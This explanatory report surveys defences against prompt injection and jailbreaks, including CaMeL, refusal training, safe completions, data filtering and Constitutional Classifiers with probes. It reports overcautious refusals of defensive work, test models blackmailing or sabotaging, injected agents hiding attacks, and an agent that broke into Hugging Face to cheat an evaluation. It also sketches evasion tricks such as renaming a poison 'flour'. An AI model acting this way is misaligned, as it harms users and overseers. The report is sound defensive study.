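The policy helped the older model a great deal, especially with payments, but made no clear difference to how often Astra disclosed data. One likely reason is that a model asks for approval only when it recognises that an action is risky, and in those cases it would often have behaved well anyway. The tests cover prompt injection as well as failures with no attacker involved, such as a model sending a file to the wrong person because it misunderstood the user.

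A confirmation step is stronger if the software pauses every outgoing message, regardless of how the model classifies it. This interrupts users constantly, and people who approve twenty harmless messages a day may stop reading them. The approval request should show the actual recipient and contents, not just the model's summary, because a model that has followed an attacker's instructions may describe the message misleadingly.

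### Separating the reader from the planner

Text from strangers can mislead a model, so some designs use two models and keep such text away from the one that decides what to do. The planner sees the user's request and chooses the actions. The reader, which has no tools, extracts information from emails and web pages.

The best-known version is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. When a user asks CaMeL to send a colleague the address from the latest invoice, the planner writes a short program to find the invoice, extract the address and send it to the colleague. It does this before either model has seen the invoice. The reader then fills in the address. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks the security rules before it sends anything. A hidden instruction in the invoice can corrupt the address, but it can't add a new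 recipient, because the planner has already chosen one.

The designers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, where it completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. That is a difference of about seven of the 97 user tasks. This seems a small loss for an assistant that handles confidential files, but its size depends on what people ask for. A fixed plan suits "send Anna the address" much better than "read my boss's email and do whatever it asks", because in the second case the system can't make the plan until it has read the email. Someone also has to write the security rules, and rules that are too strict bring back the frequent requests for approval.

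The design doesn't protect every value the reader extracts. If a bill contains a false account number, the planner may send the money to a thief even when it is right to pay the bill. A list of approved payees would prevent this, but it would create extra work whenever the user has a new supplier.

Labelling untrusted text appears to be a much weaker defence on its own than keeping that text separate from private data. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested SecAlign, a small model trained to treat text in a separate input channel as data, and found that it still leaked information. A simplified version of CaMeL stopped the leak because its planner never received the hostile page and its reader never had access to the secret. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks tailored to each defence bypassed twelve recent defences, including one that marks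 untrusted passages.

Newer designs are meant to make separation less demanding. *CapLite* (2026) adapts separation for small models. Its planner receives only the request and a list of available tools, and commits to every action that would change or send something, leaving blanks for details it has to look up.

### How often models follow injected instructions

Developers also train models to rank instructions by source, so that a command in a web page carries less weight than the user's request. This is the most convenient safeguard for users because it doesn't disable any features. But the model can mistake instructions in a file that the user wants it to follow, such as a colleague's checklist, for an attack.

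The training has improved quickly. In results Anthropic published for a Claude model in February 2026, a single injection against one kind of agent succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. According to VentureBeat, attackers had got through by the 200th attempt 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* cites the system card for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July. Attackers succeeded in 2.0% of cases within 15 attempts on a general test by the security company Gray Swan, and in none of 129 browser scenarios. With only 129 scenarios, the true failure rate on similar ones could still be about 2%.

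OpenAI's figures also fell sharply. GPT-5.6 Sol followed 3.77% of indirect injections in the company's own tests, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, resisted 99.79%, which leaves 0.21%. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and OpenAI used the same approach to train Astra, so the result probably overstates the model's resistance. On 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's competitions, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5's 2.0% came from different attacks, so it can't be compared with Astra's 8.5% to rank the two companies.

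*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts at indirect prompt injection against 13 models from several developers. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer also hid it from the user, which is a good reason not to rely on users to notice attacks. Gray Swan ran the competition with government institutes, but it was only partly independent because several of the developers sponsored it and had employees among the paper's authors.

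Those models are now out of date, and the conditions favoured the attackers because participants could read the conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for attacks of this type, not an estimate of the rates in ordinary use. But successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked. Gray Swan has continued the series, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026, with theft of private data among the goals.

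Blocking 99.79% of attacks isn't enough for a provider to stop improving, because a low failure rate can still mean many leaks when a product has millions of users. Suppose assistants read 100 million emails a day and one in 100,000 contains an injection as good as those in OpenAI's own tests, which makes 1,000 attacks a day. At a failure rate of 0.21%, about two would succeed each day, or more than 700 a year. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate, nearly 38 would succeed each day. These volumes are invented, and nobody outside the companies can easily check the real ones.

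The average may also understate the danger from a patient attacker, because it covers many different attacks, most of which fail. An attacker can test them on their own account, keep one that works and send it to thousands of people, whose assistants may then fail far more often than 0.21% of the time. But following an injected instruction doesn't always cause a leak, since the assistant may have no access to anything sensitive. A company that connects a model to sensitive files should therefore assume that some injections will succeed and decide what the assistant could disclose when they do.

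### Leaks without an attack on the model

Private conversations can also become public through ordinary product faults. In the summer of 2025, ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google's search results because users had shared them and ticked a box that made them discoverable. Many users seem not to have understood what the box did, and OpenAI removed it. Forbes then found that search engines had listed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, whose share button published them on the web without warning users.

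Software bugs can also expose private data. In March 2023, a bug in open-source software let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed the payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period.

No hidden instruction caused these leaks, so even a model with perfect resistance to prompt injection would not have prevented them. Lockdown Mode would not have kept the shared chats private either, because it does not change the sharing feature. The remedies are clearer labels, private defaults, settings that keep shared pages out of search engines, and ordinary software testing. Someone investigating a leak should first find out whether the model did anything wrong, because the fault is in the website if the model only displayed a conversation that the website then published.

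## Training a model to refuse

Developers use refusal training to try to make a model decline harmful requests, such as how to grow a dangerous virus. Website settings can't do this, although private defaults can keep shared chats out of search engines. Refusal training is developers' most basic safeguard because it is part of the model wherever the model is used, and it handles most plain requests without extra software.

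### Examples, ratings and rewards

Developers usually begin refusal training by collecting example requests and good answers to them, including refusals of harmful requests and full answers to harmless requests that sound alarming. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more probable.

The developer next collects preference ratings, in which people pick the better of the model's answers to the same request. Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so in 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model makes many of the comparisons by applying written principles. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, which predicts how highly a rater would score any answer.

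The last step is reinforcement learning. The model answers many new requests, the reward model scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the preferred and rejected answers. Others keep safety training separate for longer. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes training one copy of a model for general ability and another for safety, then teaching the final model to imitate both.

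This training makes the model tend to refuse requests that resemble the harmful ones it was trained on. The model keeps the underlying knowledge and gains no way to check who is asking. It may not even learn which information is dangerous. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse. o3 fully answered a neutrally worded technical question about igniting fireworks material, but refused a slightly more suspicious version that asked for the same information. The training had taught o3 to judge the apparent intent of the request, which is the part an attacker can most easily change.

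### Training on attacks already found

When a new jailbreak appears, developers collect the prompts that worked, pair them with refusals, and train the model again on those pairs. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) calls this sensible for a narrow problem, such as one specific jailbreak, but warns against it for broader failings.

AI can now do much of the work of developing these training methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to fix ten known failings, including compliance with jailbreaks. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method and trained the target model for about 30 minutes on a single processor. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations, and on models up to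 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

This could make repairs much faster. But the agents needed public benchmarks to track their progress, so someone had to find and measure the failing first. Good results on a second jailbreak benchmark also don't show that a model will resist unpublished methods, and new methods tend to exploit whatever the training left out.

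### Ranking instructions

Training can also teach the model to apply OpenAI's ranking of system, developer and user messages. In 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI split requests into compatible instructions, placed these in messages of different rank, and trained the model to carry out the whole request. When instructions conflicted, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction.

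Training GPT-3.5 Turbo with the method improved its resistance to attempts to extract hidden instructions by 63% and to jailbreaks by more than 30%, even though the training data included no jailbreaks. The model also refused or ignored some harmless requests that it should have followed.

A ranking is most useful when the attacker's text has a low rank, as with a command hidden in a web page. It helps less with a jailbreak, because the attacker is the user, whom the model is supposed to obey in most things. The system prompt may forbid help with hacking, but a user who claims to be testing their own server isn't openly contradicting that rule, so the model still has to decide whether it applies.

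### Reasoning over written rules

In ordinary refusal training, the model has to infer the policy from many examples of decisions. OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in December 2024 and used it for its o1 and o3 models. This method teaches the model the policy directly and trains it to reason about the policy before answering.

The developer takes a request, attaches the relevant written rules, and asks a reasoning model to consult them before it answers. A second model, also given the rules, filters out unsafe answers. The developer then removes the rules from the prompt and trains the model on the original request, the reasoning and the answer, followed by reinforcement learning. Because the reasoning refers to the rules, the model learns to recall and apply them without having them in the prompt. This avoids attaching the whole policy to every conversation, which would be simpler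 but would make each answer slower and more expensive, and the model might overlook the relevant passage.

A model trained this way may notice that a story or a coding exercise hides a request it should refuse. But it can learn to reason about safety and still fall back on its old behaviour. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) used seven reasoning models as teachers for six student models that had not been trained to reason. The larger teachers gave safer answers but didn't reliably produce safer students.

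When the researchers sampled eight answers to each harmful request, many of the requests that had produced an unsafe answer produced a safe one more than half the time. The researchers also compared the student's predictions at each token with those of the same model before safety training. The predictions differed less in unsafe answers than in safe ones, which suggests that the unsafe answers came from behavior that the training had not changed.

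The researchers used this to pick, from the eight answers, the one whose internal activity least resembled the original model's. Attack success rates fell by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, and the reduction persisted after reinforcement learning. With the fixed setting used for those figures, scores also fell by 7.6% on a mathematics test and 11.4% on a test of general knowledge, though the researchers describe the loss of general ability as minimal. Writing eight answers for every request also takes a lot of computing power.

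The student models had at most 14 billion parameters and learned from other models' reasoning, whereas OpenAI's original method trained a reasoning model on its own reasoning. The leading models may therefore retain less of their old behaviour. Still, the same model may refuse a request on one try and answer it on the next.

### Judging the answer

In August 2025 Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed safe completions, a method that rewards the model according to what its answer would enable. OpenAI used it for GPT-5. The model learns to choose among a direct answer, a refusal that offers alternatives, and a partial answer that leaves out operational detail. The partial answer is mainly for dual-use requests. For example, someone who asks how car thieves work can get an overview of well-known methods but no instructions. If the user openly says they want to do harm, the model should refuse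 even the overview.

During reinforcement learning, each answer gets a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

*r* = *h* × *s*

A severe violation scores zero for safety, so it gets no reward however useful it is. A bare refusal is safe but unhelpful, so it gets a small reward. If a bare refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and a general overview scores 0.6 and 1, multiplying the scores gives rewards of 0.1 and 0.6, and the model learns to give the overview. But an answer with slightly too much detail might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety, for a reward of 0.63. The formula discourages minor violations, but they can still get a higher reward than a safe answer, so a lot depends on how harshly the safety grader marks borderline answers.

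To test the method, OpenAI trained two models that differed only in their safety training, one to refuse and the other to give safe completions. It gave both about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, including requests for other people's private information. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use requests and about equally safe on the rest. Outside reviewers then compared the two models on 2,000 prompts without knowing which was which. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model more helpful in 30%.

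Failures with safe completions also tended to be milder. A grader rated the potential harm as moderate or high in 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers to biology prompts, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These two models differ in many other ways, so safe completions can't explain the whole difference. However, in the controlled comparison, the new method led to slightly more failures on openly malicious requests about crime, though OpenAI thinks the extra failures were probably less serious.

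Safe completions should help with the false claims of permission that appeared so often in the attackers' logs, since such a claim doesn't make the answer less dangerous. As a result, a genuine security tester gets the same general overview as an impostor. The reward depends on one prompt and one final answer, so it does little to train the model to notice a harmful project split into harmless pieces. The main tests used ordinary ChatGPT traffic, so they are better evidence about everyday use than about determined attackers.

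*ALTSTEER* (2026) adds explanations and constructive alternatives to refusals, rather than replacing refusals with partial answers. It does this by adjusting the model's internal activity, without changing which requests the model refuses.

### How far the training carries over

All these methods depend on generalisation, because no developer can train on every harmful request. Anthropic's published evidence on generalisation seems mixed. Kutasov and colleagues found that some training changed a model's behaviour in situations very unlike the examples. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

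Kutasov and colleagues studied misconduct that no user had asked for. Their tests put a model in a fictional dilemma where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. Training it on versions in which the assistant also explained its values reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1%.

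A much smaller set of examples, in which a user faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice, produced the same result. It had 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million for the largest set of dilemmas. The model trained on it also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. The rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

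The same study includes a clear case of training that generalised poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't had that training. A developer who looked only at the blackmail score would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

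Both statements can be true, because Lindsey was describing what often happens, whereas Kutasov and colleagues were describing the methods that worked best after many attempts, some of which had failed in the way Lindsey describes. Good generalisation seems possible, but it is not the default.

It also depends on the training that comes afterwards. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs, and found that the benefit lasted through reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models with identical later training could adopt different values, depending on which description of their intended behaviour they had first been trained on. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of training on documents about badly behaved AIs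 tended to disappear once the model was trained to reason. Documents about well-behaved AIs made no substantial difference in realistic chat and agent tests. Anthropic and OpenAI used different models and documents. Anthropic's reinforcement learning was also aimed at harmlessness, which should help to preserve good behaviour, while OpenAI's was aimed at reasoning.

None of this is certain to apply to jailbreaks, where a user is trying to change the model's behaviour. The most relevant result probably comes from a simpler experiment, in which Anthropic added more varied system prompts and descriptions of unneeded tools to its existing training on harmful requests and jailbreak attempts. That training had mostly consisted of plain chats. Behaviour on the dilemmas then improved faster, although the users' requests were unchanged. Refusals trained only in chats may not carry over to a coding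 agent, so developers should vary the setting as well as the request.

### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can remove dangerous knowledge from the pretraining text, so that the model never learns it, instead of training the model to withhold it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered text and some on the original.

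The filtering had up to two stages. Software first searched each document for terms from a list of specialist biology vocabulary. More than 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight into the training set, and the rest were flagged. In the two-stage version, a small classifier then identified harmless documents among those flagged, such as general biology texts, and these were kept. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

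The researchers tested the models on harmless questions about dual-use biology that serve as a proxy for more dangerous knowledge. Multiple-choice scores can be misleading, since always choosing the longest answer gave 46% accuracy on the original benchmark, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and ran another version in which the model never saw the options together. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge didn't noticeably decline.

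The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues caution that someone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands, so computing power isn't much of an obstacle. Good training text may be a bigger one, since the collection they used, together with its test questions, had cost more than $200,000 to produce.

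Filtering failed when the researchers put the information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions and supplied a passage containing each answer, and the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered ones. A model with a search tool can find such passages itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same tool could read them without the model's help. That is a fair reply for a single fact, but it is less convincing when a strong model can combine many papers and explain them to a beginner.

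Filtering training data also seems to remove knowledge more effectively than attitudes. Earlier researchers who removed toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to jailbreak, perhaps because a model has to recognise abuse to refuse it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove precise facts because they come from few documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or compliant.

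A model doesn't necessarily need to know a subject well to learn to refuse questions about it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens about medicine, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from the training data. An unfiltered model could match their largest filtered model on medical text with about one seven-thousandth of the computing, compared with about one-thirtieth when whole documents were removed instead. Token filtering also did less damage than document filtering to the model's knowledge of related subjects such as biology. The token-filtered models still learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did.

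The effect grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging, but the largest one tested had only 1.8 billion parameters. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the general science it keeps, and experiments at this size can't rule that out. Filtering also takes knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers. Anthropic has described a possible compromise, a training method that confines dual-use knowledge to particular modules that the company can switch on or off.

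### Open-weight models

Refusals in an open-weight model are easy to train away because the model still has the knowledge it was trained to withhold. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier research which found that post-training usually adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities and rarely changes the abilities themselves. Further training can remove the wrapper without teaching the model anything difficult. A company can also weaken the refusals by accident when it adapts a model to its own documents. FAR.AI's *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* reports that the difference between what a model will do with and without its safeguards often widens as models get larger.

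Researchers have tried to make the safeguards last. One method, circuit breaking, trains the model so that its internal activity becomes scrambled when it deals with a dangerous subject. Another, latent adversarial training, disturbs the model's internal activity to provoke bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well anyway. Both can work well against clever prompts, but O'Brien and colleagues report that at most several hundred steps of further training can consistently undo the existing methods. In their tests, circuit breaking quickly wore off even when they trained the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles. The filtered models didn't recover the missing knowledge after the same training.

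The two approaches complement each other. Filtering is weak against dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and circuit breaking made models worse at using that information. Models with both defences resisted more types of attack than models with either alone. But every combination failed when the researchers both retrained the model and gave it the relevant text. They also tried adding false information about dangerous biology to the training data, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

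When a closed model fails to refuse, the company can add a classifier, suspend the account or release a repaired version. None of these measures affects a copy of an open-weight model on someone else's computer. A developer can publish a classifier along with the weights, but the person running the model can leave it out. A company that hosts an open-weight model can add all the usual safeguards to its own service, but a determined attacker will use a private copy. The developer therefore last has full control when it decides whether to publish the weights, and it should make that decision assuming that some users will remove the refusals.

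### The cost of refusing too much

Stricter training also makes models refuse people with good reasons to ask. A model may refuse to help a programmer "kill" a process because the word appears in so many violent requests. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) measures the trade-off with 500 adversarial prompts about weapons, terrorism and crime, each paired with a harmless request on a similar subject. Models get a score from 0 to 100 on each set of prompts, and lower is better on both.

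| Model | Risk score on adversarial prompts | Over-refusal score on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 |
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.06 |

Newer models have replaced all four, so the scores are weak evidence about today's products. They do show why a refusal rate is meaningless on its own, since a model that refused everything would have a perfect risk score. The trade-off between risk and over-refusal also varies between models. Compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 had a risk score less than 8 points higher but an over-refusal score only a quarter as large, so the quality of the training matters as well as its strictness. The benchmark left out hacking, partly because its designers couldn't separate legitimate from harmful uses clearly enough to grade the answers.

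For the most serious harms, a developer might accept many false refusals, but even very strict training wouldn't be enough. If a model refuses a disguised request 99% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. That risk is unacceptable for a biological weapon, though it is tolerable for most subjects, because one bad answer does limited damage and the attacker could often have found the information elsewhere.

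Refusal training also relies on the same model to interpret a request and decide whether to refuse it, so a disguised request that misleads the model also defeats its safeguard. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes separate classifiers that guard against help with chemical and biological weapons. A classifier can block an answer after the main model has agreed to give it, and the company can improve the classifier without retraining the main model.

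## Screening requests and answers

Before a company can train a classifier, it has to decide what the classifier should block. This is fairly easy for nerve gas, which hardly anyone has a good reason to make, but much harder for hacking, because so much of it also has legitimate uses.

### Four tiers for cybersecurity

After restoring access to Fable 5 in July 2026, Anthropic published the four categories that it trains the model's cybersecurity classifiers to tell apart.

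| Tier | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-ins to test security, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block, until Anthropic can better confirm who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
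| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, log analysis, incident response | Allow |

The tiers are based on how much a request would help attackers compared with defenders. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading security software to test it. It blocks them anyway because they can do so much harm and are common in real attacks.

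Requests to search for software flaws fall into two tiers, depending on uplift, or how much the model adds to what other widely available models can do. If those models can find a flaw, Anthropic sees little danger in letting Fable 5 find it too, since defenders gain more from knowing about it than attackers do. A request can therefore move to a lower tier just because rival models have improved. The rule is hard to apply because nobody knows how difficult a flaw is to find until someone has found it. In September Anthropic simplified matters by letting everyone use the next version, Fable 5.1, to look for flaws in source code.

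These categories describe what Anthropic wants. A classifier scores how likely a request is to be harmful, and the company chooses the threshold score at which blocking starts. A lower threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Anthropic creates the safety margin by deliberately setting the threshold low, and it made that margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. When the classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to a less capable model, so a user whose harmless request is blocked usually gets a weaker answer rather than none.

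### The complaint from defenders

Many security professionals think the margin is far too wide. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports on an open letter that dozens of them signed in June 2026, mainly to oppose the US export controls. The letter also called Fable 5's safeguards notoriously oversensitive and said they became a joke among security workers on launch day because the model refused basic defensive tasks.

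Katie Moussouris, one of the signatories, repeated the complaint in July. Anthropic had by then added a classifier in response to a reported jailbreak and conceded that it would flag more harmless coding and debugging. In *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, published by Luta Security, the company she founded, Moussouris replies that coding and debugging are defenders' daily work. She argues that attackers can switch to open-weight or foreign models, while most of the organisations that need help will never qualify for Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic reserves for vetted users. She also mocks a biology filter that reacted to bee flatulence.

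A more serious example came from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into part of its systems, and its security team had to make sense of more than 17,000 recorded events. The team first sent the logs to leading commercial models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own computers and did in hours what would usually take days. (OpenAI later traced the intrusion to its own models, which had been looking for a way to cheat in an evaluation.)

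Fortune (2026) reports that the blocked model came from a leading US company, which Hugging Face didn't name. Anthropic's tiers class log analysis after an attack as benign, so the block was a false positive if other developers draw the line in a similar place. Classifiers can easily make this mistake because the same commands appear in an attacker's plan and in the victim's records. Hugging Face said it wasn't arguing against safeguards on commercial models. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines, which also avoids sending stolen passwords to an outside company. A small hospital without machines that can run such a model would have been much worse off.

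Anthropic replies that it expected the false positives to frustrate people and accepted them so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely. It gives the same reason for blocking almost every biology request at launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months.

This is a good answer for someone who wants help with mathematics, but not for a defender whose field is blocked. Moussouris's point that attackers have other models is convincing for tasks those models can do, which Anthropic's own tiers rate as low risk, but less so for tasks that only the most capable model can do. The disagreement is about how many requests need the most capable model, and a classifier has to guess from the text whether a given request does.

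Better rules can also reduce the number of harmless requests that classifiers flag. In August, Anthropic rewrote its biology classifier's rules to describe harmless uses, such as interpreting lab results, in detail. It also consulted experts inside and outside the company and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no figure, so outsiders can't tell whether detection got worse. Professional work in virology and toxicology stayed blocked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 had fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, but more than the less capable Opus 5.

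### From written rules to a filter

The biology classifier came from a method that Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original version:

1. Staff write a "constitution", which lists the kinds of content to allow and to block. It allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas.
2. Claude uses these rules to write a large number of example requests and answers of each kind.
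3. Anthropic varies the examples by translating them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers learn to recognise the content in an unfamiliar form.
4. It trains one classifier on requests and another on answers. It also adds harmless requests written by a contractor, to reduce false positives.
5. In use, the input classifier screens the request, and the output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

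Synthetic examples are useful because real requests for help with chemical weapons are rare and developers only need to generate a new batch when the rules change. Anthropic also uses other training data. SC Media reports that the company trained Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers partly on attacks generated by its automated red-teamers.

Anthropic tested the classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 jailbreak prompts it had generated. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. The model with classifiers also refused about 19 more of 5,000 ordinary conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points that was not statistically significant. The classifiers increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

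Anthropic also offered up to $15,000 to people who could jailbreak an earlier prototype of the system. Over two months, 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to find one jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions, and none succeeded. But this prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. The low refusal rate was measured on the later system, so the two results don't show that one system both withstood 3,000 hours of attacks and rarely refused harmless requests.

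A public challenge in February 2025 tested the improved system with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent a total of about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got the system to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and that another had found a borderline case.

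In some ways the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the answer in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have fixed them and investigated accounts that repeatedly triggered them. But a real attacker would not be limited to seven days.

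### Judging the whole exchange

The original design was vulnerable because one classifier read only the request and the other read only the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers got past it by making the harmful content hard to recognise from either one alone. For example, if the request tells the model to call a poison "flour", the answer looks like a recipe to a classifier that hasn't read the request.

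Anthropic replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It checks the request, then checks the answer alongside the request as the answer is generated. This classifier was larger than the old output classifier, so the system cost 50% more to run.

To save money, the researchers added a cheap first stage that screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the better classifier. The first stage can be overcautious because a false alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal. It passed on about 10% of traffic in the first version and about 5.5% in the final version, which used a probe instead of the cheap classifier.

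| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Red-teaming attempts | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

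A jailbreak is "high-risk" here if it got answers to at least six of eight target questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system. Their one high-risk jailbreak took 30 hours to find, and no attack got answers to all eight questions at that level of detail.

Anthropic's headline figure of a 40-fold reduction in computing is relative to the exchange classifier, which is computationally heavy. Relative to the 2025 design, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1% to computing when it protects Claude Opus 4, so the extra computing is no longer much of a reason to leave it out.

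The same post reports an 87% drop in refusals, comparing the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 rate of 0.38%. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of real traffic, and compared with that rate, the drop is about a third. The two intermediate systems refused less traffic than the final one.

The evidence that the final system is harder to jailbreak is also weaker than the table suggests. At the older design's rate, red-teamers would have found about four high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts. They found one, but the difference could be due to chance. The attempts on the two designs also came from different groups with different incentives. The bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system without a probe, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, using automated tools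 and a lot of effort.

### How a probe works

The earlier finding that a model's internal activity can register harm even when the model goes on to answer is what makes probes useful. The model has to compute this activity anyway, so reading it costs almost nothing. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each internal value by a learned weight and adds up the results:

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

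*a* is the list of internal values at the current token, *w* holds the weights, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations, more than 20,000 times as many.

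A probe has to score every token, but each of its training examples has only one label for the whole exchange. A harmful answer may begin with two harmless paragraphs. If training penalized the probe for scoring those paragraphs as harmless, it would learn to flag ordinary text. The researchers therefore gave most weight in training to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one alarming word wouldn't be enough to trigger a block. Both changes reduced the attack success rate on a set of about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, and they worked best together.

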